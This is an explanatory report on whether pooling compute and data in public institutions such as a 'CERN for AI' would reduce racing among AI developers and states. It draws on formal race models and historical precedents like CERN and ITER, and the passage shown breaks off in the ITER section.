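# Pooling compute and data in public institutions to reduce competition between AI developers: benefits and risks

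## What would be pooled, and which competition it is meant to reduce

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) each assemble their own computing power and data. Since 2017, researchers, universities and governments have proposed putting some of both into public institutions that many users could share. Their aims include helping scientists who lack computers, making AI safer, and making Europe independent of American firms. Another hope is that pooling would reduce competition. In its simplest form, the argument is that developers who drew on shared computing power and data would have less reason to race for their own.

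Here, a developer is any company, state body or laboratory that trains AI models. Compute is the processing capacity (chips, power, data centres) used to train and run those models. A public pool is any publicly governed institution that holds compute or data for several users or members. Racing is a narrower form of competition in which being first is worth so much that developers give up safety or caution for speed, for instance by shortening a safety test because a rival might release next week. Two phone makers that cut their prices are competing but not racing. Ordinary competition is clearly useful, so the claim that pooling reduces competition is interesting only if it holds for racing.

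### What compute and data do

A model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. To train the model, the developer feeds it data, such as a passage of text without its next word. A computer compares the model's prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Everything the model learns comes from the data, and the adjustments require compute, or processing power.

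In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare compute to an engine and data to its fuel. The compute a training run needs depends on the number of weights, the volume and quality of the data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training algorithm. Training a model with twice the weights on twice the text takes roughly four times the compute. General performance has improved predictably with more compute, so developers that can get more chips usually want them.

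Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. These chips are hard to get because a few firms dominate their design, their fabrication, and the machines that print their circuits. Sastry and colleagues describe the whole supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly when demand does. While one developer is using a chip for a training run, no one else can use it.

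Unlike compute, data can be copied without the holder losing it. It is scarce because it can be expensive to produce and because owners may be unwilling to share it. Developers pay people to label examples and grade models' answers, and one estimate put the cost of this work at $5 billion for 2023. Owners of other valuable data, such as hospital records or company archives, have legal or commercial reasons to keep it private.

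Pooling means different things for compute and data. A compute pool has a fixed number of chips, so somebody must decide who gets them and for how long. Every member of a data pool can use the same collection once the owners have agreed. Neither pool includes the other two inputs to AI development, algorithms and skilled people, and a developer with better algorithms will get more out of the same hours on the same machine.

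The simple claim that pooling reduces competition is also incomplete, because shared inputs make it cheaper to take part but do not by themselves change what the winner gains by being first. In formal models of racing, that gain is a separate quantity.

### Three competitions

People who want to "reduce competition in AI" may mean any of three kinds. Companies compete to build and sell the best models. States compete for economic and military advantage. University researchers and small companies compete with large firms, on very unequal terms, for the resources they need to do serious work.

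Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a decentralised network in which partners from around the world contribute compute, data and talent to high-impact projects. This could matter a great deal to scientists without a computing cluster, but it gives Google or OpenAI no reason to move a release date and governments no reason to trust each other.

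The contest between companies looks like a problem of assurance, at least from inside one of them: a company might slow down if it knew the others would too. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. He answered "I think so", and added that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as the field came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026) takes the exchange from a newsletter. His answer didn't commit him to anything, but the condition is informative because it concerns what the other companies do rather than a shortage of chips.

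A government could end competition between its leading AI companies by merging them into one national project, but competition with other states would continue and might intensify. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Such a programme would concentrate national resources with the declared aim of winning the race.

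Reducing competition between states can leave competition between companies unchanged. Rendall and colleagues want Chinese experts included in the existing international forums on AI safety, and they want states to give away solutions to safety problems. Their precedent comes from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. If this worked, the United States and China might fear each other's AI programmes less, but two companies in California would still want to reach the market first.

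The European proposals show that one institution can reduce one kind of competition while increasing another. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argues for a joint European effort partly on the ground that Europe's developers could "steal a march on global competitors" in trustworthy AI. European states would then duplicate less of one another's work, and the world would have one more serious competitor. Gaining a lead may be a good reason to build the institution, but it is a reason to compete harder and shouldn't be counted as a reduction in racing.

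### Three forms of public pool

Institutions with similar names would do quite different work, and the most useful way to sort them is by who trains the models.

A shared facility lends compute or data to outside users but trains no frontier models of its own, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" are an example. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* describes four computing centres, run as public-private partnerships and open to all companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced them with a promise of access for all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", according to EUbusiness. She said the access was for developing the most advanced very large models. A facility that succeeded on those terms would narrow the gap between small and large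 developers. It could also increase the number of developers able to compete near the frontier, and it is not obvious why that would make any of them more careful.

In a shared laboratory, the institution builds or studies advanced models itself while other developers carry on. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a European institute of this kind, which would focus on the scientific problem of trustworthy AI and pursue several research bets in parallel. The Centre makes a modest and fairly plausible argument about racing in its discussion of a similar European plan, the Frontier AI Initiative. It says public backing would protect the initiative's staff from commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish", so they could put research ahead of near-term capabilities. Developers outside the initiative would still feel that pressure, and possibly somewhat more of it if the laboratory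 did well. The initiative would also hand over the companies it had incubated once private investors could take them on, and those companies would then enter the market from which it had sheltered them.

The most far-reaching proposal is a single project that replaces the competing frontier developers within a country, an alliance or the world. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes a version in which companies and countries merge their frontier efforts. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares AI today to a world where each builder has to put up a whole building alone, without the time or expertise to do it well, because the law forbids builders to team up or because they distrust one another's countries. He says he is not sure that his plan is the right one overall, but he thinks it deserves serious consideration.

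Rendall and colleagues group his idea with other schemes for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, and trace the pattern to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Of the three forms, this is the only one that would remove the rivals outright, so it promises to reduce racing the most. It also requires the most, because everyone who could build a frontier model has to join or stop. A survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were surely far from the frontier. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make very powerful AI possible on widely accessible hardware in the long run, and controlling the big data centres would then no longer be enough.

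### How "CERN for AI" came to mean so many things

Most of these proposals have at some point been called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Chatham House, CERN's founders set it up in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale beyond the means of any single country. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre.

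That summer, Marcus called for an international mission to make AI a public good in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, published in the New York Times and reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat. His worry was very different from the current one: he thought AI was moving too slowly, and nothing in the article is about slowing anybody down. He thought university laboratories were too small for a problem like machine reading, which needs advances in parsing, knowledge representation and inference all at once. Corporate laboratories had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He envied physicists their large, tightly defined projects and their habit of sharing results with the world.

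A similar complaint in the United States prompted a different proposal. In 2020, Stanford University led a campaign for a national research cloud, a shared facility through which the federal government would give academic researchers access to computing power and public datasets. This would address only the third of the three competitions.

Meanwhile, the CERN label spread. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has used it since 2018 for publicly owned infrastructure and research, as its *CERN for AI* documents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes two bodies that are often merged under the label: a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access to the most advanced AI, and an "AI Safety Project" to bring leading researchers together on safety. In March 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", one of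 several differing European plans that PubAffairs Bruxelles lists. Marcus also changed his position, and in a later post on his own site he counts himself among those who favour a CERN for AI safety. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under the name.

Some longtime supporters of the CERN label have lost patience with how it is used. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* compares the Commission's initiatives with features that CLAIRE's members credit for CERN's success, including a founding treaty, purely public money, and independence from industry and from any single nation. It finds that the initiatives fall far short. The Commission hardly disputes this. When Swissinfo asked whether Switzerland, CERN's host, would have a part in its plans, a spokeswoman replied that the reference to CERN was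 symbolic. A proposal's name is therefore less useful for judging it than who will train models, on whose chips, and what happens to the developers who stay outside.

### Are states racing at all?

A pool can reduce a race between states only if there is one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than AGI. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it means to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which reminds them of earlier cases where groups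 with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat. Even American conduct seems inconsistent to them, because the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Many prominent Americans disagree. President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States leads China. The political scientist Graham Allison places AI at the front of the fiercest great-power rivalry in history and thinks the United States can win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most careful version of the argument in June 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety when the dangerous moment comes, and can then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that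 this plan assumes China would neither strike first nor refuse the terms, and that the American government would care about safety. They see little sign that the present one does.

Neither side has decisive evidence. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would have good reason to hide, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The chip sales are ambiguous too, because a government can believe there is a race and still give way to an exporter. On the other hand, speeches by American politicians and executives show what Americans believe about China, but they don't establish what China is doing.

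One side can also start trading safety for speed on its own, and that trade is what makes a race harmful. Rendall and colleagues report that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A government that opposes regulation for this reason is making that trade whether or not its rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. A pool that Western governments presented as their way to win would help spread that story.

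## Testing whether pooling would slow a race

A public pool could change how many developers compete, how evenly matched they are, how much each fears a rival winning and what they know about one another. Some of these changes would slow a race and others would speed it up. Formal models help to separate the effects, because a modeller can change one factor and hold the rest constant. Few modellers had a pool in mind, and their numbers aren't forecasts, but the models do indicate which features a pool would need in order to slow a race.

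### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the usual starting point. It models several developers competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. For example, a developer with capability 1.4 and safety 0.6 scores 0.8 and loses to a less capable rival with capability 1.3 and safety 0.3, which scores 1.0.

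After that, the outcome depends only on the winner's precautions. A winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of building a successful AI and a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

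Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. In one case, nobody knows any developer's capability, even their own. They think this is close to real AI research, where people know their resources but not how hard the problem is. With n developers, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A developer that cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

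They also solve two other cases. If each developer knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks that the strong ones can avoid. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader considers only the runner-up and sets its safety at its lead divided by e, which is just low enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas imply for some sample values.

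| Spread of capability (μ) and enmity (e) | Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Reducing enmity never increases the danger, but adding developers usually does. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when developers know nobody's capabilities, including their own. At low enmity, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. More developers can be safer when capability counts for much more than corner-cutting and each developer knows only its own capability. The danger is then 1 percent with five developers and 3 percent with two, because only weak developers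 cut corners, and a weak one rarely wins among five. Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use for this exception, partly because developers who split up would have to forget what they knew of each other.

They do recommend merging. They also suggest reducing enmity by sharing technologies, running joint projects and agreeing on common aims, all of which a pool might do. Merging into a single project lowers n, but a shared laboratory that builds frontier models adds one, and a shared facility may add several.

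They think people can do little about μ, because the technology largely determines it, but a compute pool might change it. The model depends on how far developers differ in capability, relative to what they can gain by skimping on safety. Lending chips to the weaker developers narrows the differences, which makes a disaster more likely, or at best no less likely, in all three cases. So levelling the field, which advocates of public compute like best about it, counts against it here.

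An experiment with human players suggests the opposite. In the idealised race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If developers who are behind take more risks, helping them catch up could make the race safer. A game is weak evidence about how companies and ministries behave, but the precipice model has no behavioural evidence behind it. Whether more equal access makes a race safer is an open question, so a proposal that assumes the answer is incomplete.

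### The number of contestants and the size of the prize

A simple model of a spending contest, used here only as an illustration, separates the effect of the number of developers from the effect of the prize's size. Suppose n equal developers compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest. Each developer spends until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by less than a dollar. In equilibrium, each spends V(n−1)/n², and together they spend V(n−1)/n.

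If V is 100, five developers spend 16 each, or 80 in total. If mergers leave only two, they spend 25 each, or 50 in total. If a government instead funds a sixth developer that plays to win, each of the original five cuts its spending from 16 to 13.9, but the total rises to 83.3. This is the simplest version of the worry that a public pool just adds a competitor. The increase is small with five existing developers but would be much larger with two, since a third would raise the total from 50 to 66.7.

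Prize-sharing, which gives the losers part of the winner's gain, reduces spending more than merging does. If the five developers split half the prize equally whatever the outcome, each is guaranteed 10 and they compete only for the remaining 50. Total spending falls to 40, which is less than the two merged developers spend, and all five stay in the field.

Cheaper compute has the opposite effect. If a shared facility paid half of every developer's compute bill, each of the five developers would still spend 16 of its own money but would get compute worth 32. The subsidy would double the resources going into the race without changing the prize.

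The contest model omits safety, so a fall in spending might mean either a calmer race or fewer safety tests. It treats developers as equal, though real ones differ in talent, chips and customers. It also doesn't include time, so it can't measure the speed of development, which is what people who fear a race mostly care about.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both danger and time. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers finish this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the research share that is best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of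 catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then splits the gap in catastrophe probability between two causes of racing. Developers want the prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap, but this share depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, that average drops to 44 percent.

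Part of this apparently good support for targeting the prize comes from how Gan set up the analysis. Gan sets the developers' sensitivity to the contest at whatever level makes them race at the assumed speed, and so attributes to the prize whatever the other motives can't explain. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no level of sensitivity produces that speed.

Estimates of how much delay a given cut in research produces may be more useful to anyone designing a pool. Because compute keeps growing while a developer holds back, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months, from 18 to 22.1 months, though persuading a pool's members to make that cut would be a remarkable diplomatic achievement. Under Gan's arrival formula, delaying arrival to 69 months requires a share of roughly 0.06 percent, which is nearly a halt.

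Gan's results mostly match the simple contest's: each developer races harder when there are more of them, provided that the danger from the whole industry at a given research share doesn't depend on their number. If each developer instead adds a fixed danger of its own, individual developers may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Some other models have only two players, so they can't show the effect of a new entrant. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, lists this among its limitations and notes that companies and smaller states may be racing too.

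### Openness

Members of a pool tend to know what the others are doing, because they share machines, publish results and can often see who has booked what. In the precipice model this is mostly harmful, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions.

That conclusion depends on the race happening only once. Stafford and Trager (2022) object in *The IAEA Solution* that over a longer period, rivals can also use information to check promises and punish anyone who breaks them, which is impossible in a one-shot model. They also attribute the harm to the assumptions that everyone knows exactly what it takes to outdo a rival and that doing slightly more is certain to win the whole prize. They expect information to do more good as long as nobody knows what the decisive breakthrough requires.

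*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can each change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading company's capability passes the safety level, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable but pacing is, meaning that the leader stops at some distance from the safety level and waits. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable. If the companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a company that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A pool would therefore help sustain pacing if it shortened the time between a developer gaining a capability and others learning of it.

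Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress favours pacing. This is probably the best theoretical case for a shared laboratory that works on safety, because it helps without any company having to merge or leave. However, racing remains a stable outcome even when safety progress nearly matches the companies' top speed.

Gan argues for openness about findings rather than visibility. If every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. In the model, developers then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and withhold some research, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published.

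So "openness" covers disclosures with different effects. Learning that a rival is two months behind gives a developer a reason to hurry. Having the rival's results removes much of that reason. Seeing how much compute the rival uses for research makes an agreement between the two worth signing. A pool's rules should specify which of these disclosures are required, because a general commitment to transparency leaves that unclear.

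### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager model a bargain between two states in which the leader shares knowledge in exchange for its rival's restraint. In each period, a state can fund research, which sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be the decisive one, "transformative AI", and nobody knows in advance which. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, and a state benefits more from knowledge that its rival lacks.

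Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good. The leader is sure to finish first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without doing the research, and both have fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

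The bargain sometimes works best when the laggard is very far behind, but not always. When ordinary AI is worth little, a distant laggard gives up even without a deal. When accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share with a rival at any distance to stop it from experimenting. But if ordinary AI is worth more and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, the bargain works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

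In one worked example, the bargain holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard thinks its chances of winning are good enough to keep racing. At three or more, the leader has too little to fear from the laggard and stops sharing. With other values, the bargain holds at several gaps, but if ordinary AI is valuable enough, it holds at none. Reducing the harm from losing can also prevent a bargain. When Stafford and Trager lower it from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader would never keep one.

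Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail because the gap between the two then grows. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal. Payments do work in some of the cases that Stafford and Trager examine, including some where sharing fails. Some sharing deals also hold even when one side can't observe whether the other is cheating.

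Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons could obtain civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build a bomb and only nine have, but the evidence for the bargain is mixed. They cite studies finding that civilian assistance made states more likely to pursue weapons, and the scholar Dane Swango, who denies that the treaty was such a trade.

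If they are right, a pool could be the channel for such a trade, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for nuclear know-how. But the pool would have to make access conditional on holding back, because a laggard that gets the knowledge either way loses nothing by racing. Compute is also less suited to this trade than knowledge. The leader can share last year's discoveries and keep its lead, whereas the laggard could use borrowed chips to work on next year's.

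Someone would also have to measure the gap precisely, since a bargain that works with a gap of two discoveries fails with a gap of three. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

### When two countries can hold back

Many people describe the American and Chinese AI programmes as a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. The post illustrates the dilemma with nuclear arms. A country loses 1 point by building a bomb, but takes 2 points from its rival if it builds one alone. Each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and each loses 1 point. Both would have been better off if neither had built.

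*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, gives a condition under which it does. In the paper's model, each of two countries either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates at the expense of safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has some chance x, below one half, of getting there first.

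The gain from accelerating against a cautious rival is then (0.5 − x)(A − B). If it exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller than c, mutual caution becomes stable, but so does mutual acceleration, because once a rival has accelerated, the danger exists anyway and holding back only means falling behind. Both countries then need to start out cautious, which requires each to have some way of knowing what the other is doing.

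In an invented example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The temptation is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, so a shared danger of 10 isn't enough to restrain anyone. If a prize-sharing agreement moves 20 from the winner to the loser, the temptation falls to 0.2 × 40, or 8, and the same danger makes caution stable. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar model of a frontrunner and a rival, in which the winner's advantage is also a separate quantity, W, and the loser of a safe race receives 1 − W.) A pool that held enough of the world's chips could get a similar result by raising x, since a country would then gain less by accelerating. Lending compute to both sides on equal terms would not necessarily change anything in the condition.

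Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI arrives at random in one round and ordinary AI yields returns until then. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, and both countries get higher interim returns when both are cautious than when both accelerate, the threat of a permanent race can keep them careful. A pool could add to those returns, for example by producing medical research that only members who show restraint may use. But the returns count for less as AGI gets nearer, so this incentive weakens when restraint matters most.

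The model assumes that both countries see the same risks and that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues list both assumptions among its limits, and add that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building frontier models. They still expect countries to have an incentive to accelerate until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger.

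Root, also at RAND, is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He finds that cooperation would give the United States and China the highest growth, but that the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He also finds that repeated play makes matters worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. He agrees with them that shared risks, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create room for cooperation.

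### Whether a merger would provoke rivals

Pooling into a single project should reduce the number of competitors the most, so it is the fairest test of the claim that pooling slows a race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which its publisher calls a rough research note, treats the race among Western companies separately from the race with China.

Merging the Western companies would remove most of the racing among them, though perhaps less than it seems, because teams inside one project can race each other. Rivalry also makes companies more careful in some ways, since they look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Regulation might restrain the companies without a merger. Forethought therefore argues that one project should be compared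 with several well-regulated ones, and that the difference could be modest.

The point about rivalry is the weaker of the two. Customers can notice a rude chatbot, but they can't easily tell whether its developer skipped a test for dangerous capabilities. The point about regulation is sound if governments are willing to regulate. A government that refuses to regulate for fear of falling behind China might still agree to a merger in order to beat China, and then the well-regulated alternative wouldn't be available.

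The effect of pooling on a race with China depends on the size of the American lead. Merging compute could lengthen that lead, which would leave more time for the late slowdown that Aschenbrenner has in mind. Going faster now might therefore reduce racing overall. In the precipice model, too, a leader with a larger lead chooses more safety. At enmity 1, a leader known to all to be 0.2 ahead chooses safety 0.2, and one known to be 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8.

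Forethought gives several reasons why the US lead might not grow. China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it faster. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects might produce fewer ideas. China could also try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even a longer lead helps only if the leader uses it to be cautious, and a project that politicians had promoted as the way to beat China would be hard to pause at the crucial moment. Forethought's best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify. It is unsure whether a merger would make theft of the model's weights more or less likely. Forethought leans against merging mainly because that would concentrate power.

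Its guess about China is plausible, but no model can supply evidence of how a government would react to something that hasn't happened. The other work adds two reasons for concern. In the knowledge bargain, a leader that gets too far ahead may stop sharing, so a merger could make developers at home more cautious but end the sharing that could secure caution abroad. Rendall and colleagues expect states to be quick to use force in a crisis if they fear that the balance of power is shifting, and the sudden merger of all Western compute would be a very visible shift. A laboratory run jointly by the United States and China would avoid this provocation but would need far more trust.

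### Signs that a pool is slowing or feeding a race

The most direct measure of whether pooling slows a race is the share of compute that members give to capability research, on the pool's machines and on their own. The pool's usage records aren't enough, because a developer can move its safety work onto public chips and use its own freed chips for another training run. Outsiders can more easily see orders for chips and contracts for data centres. If members postpone these after joining, the pool is replacing private capacity; if they don't, the public chips add to it, as in the contest with the subsidy.

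Release decisions are harder to fake. A developer that finishes a model, sees a rival release one and still completes its planned tests has given up an earlier release. If developers shorten their tests whenever a rival announces a model, the race is continuing regardless of what the pool's members have signed. A delay alone is weak evidence that the race has slowed, because late chips and failed training runs also cause delays.

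A third measure is the number of developers at the frontier, especially those that could not have got there without the pool. Abroad, signs that the pool is intensifying the race would include a government starting a centralised programme, tightening secrecy or buying many more chips soon after the pool is announced. Timing alone is weak evidence because governments prepare budgets long in advance, but the evidence is stronger if officials cite the pool as their reason. If another country asked to join or adopted a matching limit on research, that would be evidence that the pool is slowing the race.

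Pledges and audits are weaker evidence of how fast companies are moving. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects no slowdown from it, because each company can still choose its own pace and gains as much as before from going faster. A pool could likewise pass every audit and publish excellent safety research while its members raced. To find out whether the pool had slowed them, its managers would need figures on research shares, chip orders and test periods from the years before it opened. They would have to start collecting these figures before anyone had a reason to make them look good.

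## What earlier shared projects in science and industry did to competition

Governments and companies have pooled expensive research before, and people who propose a public pool for AI usually have one of five projects in mind: a physics laboratory, a fusion reactor, a satellite network, a consortium of chip makers and the effort to read the human genome. These projects show what happened to rivalry once a pool existed, but not whether pooling makes a dangerous race safer, because none of them was building something its makers thought might cause a global catastrophe. For each project, this section describes what the members pooled, why they joined, what happened to competition and where the comparison with AI fails.

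### CERN

CERN's member states pool money to build particle accelerators, each contributing according to its national income. The founding convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to publish its results. Every member state has one vote on the governing council, whatever it pays, and sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists. Chatham House thinks this arrangement protects CERN from capture by companies or by any single state.

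Science|Business gives the usual explanation for why states joined CERN, which is that no European country could keep up with the United States and the Soviet Union alone. A blog post by Konrad Seifert gives a less idealistic account. European physicists were leaving for better-equipped American laboratories. Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much of the work of founding CERN, turned down a chair in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy there shocked him, and he wanted a machine big enough to keep his colleagues in Europe. According to Seifert, the American government wanted a large laboratory without reactors to bind West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe, and the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution at UNESCO in June 1950 to get it started.

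Seifert calls his account a patchwork of inferences, so his claims about American motives need better evidence. If he is right, CERN reduced a dangerous competition by giving physicists harmless, interesting work instead. That would be a precedent for a shared laboratory that draws good researchers into safety work, and a better one than the usual account of CERN as a way to pool costs.

CERN largely ended the contest within Europe to own the biggest accelerator, but competition with other blocs continued. The Soviet Union and its allies founded a joint institute at Dubna in 1956, and CERN and Fermilab, near Chicago, both searched for the Higgs boson until CERN found it in 2012. CERN also kept some internal rivalry. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors on the same accelerator and analysed their data independently, so each could catch the other's mistakes. This arrangement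 is worth copying, because one worry about merging AI developers is that nobody would be left to find their faults.

A particle physics team that comes second loses some glory and perhaps a Nobel Prize, but it can read the winner's paper the same week and use everything in it. In the precipice model's terms, enmity was low and the prize was small, so CERN never had to restrain anybody. Its record is therefore poor evidence about a field where the winner might gain a fortune or a military advantage.

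Another difference is that physicists came to CERN because its machine existed nowhere else, whereas the leading AI companies already have their own computing equipment. Chatham House expects that an AI institute devoted to safety would be unlikely to control the most capable systems and would depend on companies to tell it about theirs. However, a public body can add computer chips in batches, so it might reach a useful size much sooner than CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build.

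Two recent papers are cautious about the CERN analogy. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics is an unusual kind of research. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would periodically bring experts together to assess the field. Such a body would cost much less and would suit research that is spread over many places, but it would not pool compute or data. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) draws on CERN's history to clarify what "CERN for AI" means, and identifies five distinct concepts. It assesses them with Porter's five forces, a business strategy framework that covers, among other things, how much power suppliers, customers and new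 entrants have over an organisation. This is a sensible tool for assessing an AI institute, because the institute would have to buy chips in the same market as the companies.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, so the two main rivals in AI both belong to it. The idea came out of the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the members signed the present agreement in 2006. Europe, as host, bears about 45 percent of the cost, and each of the others bears about 9 percent.

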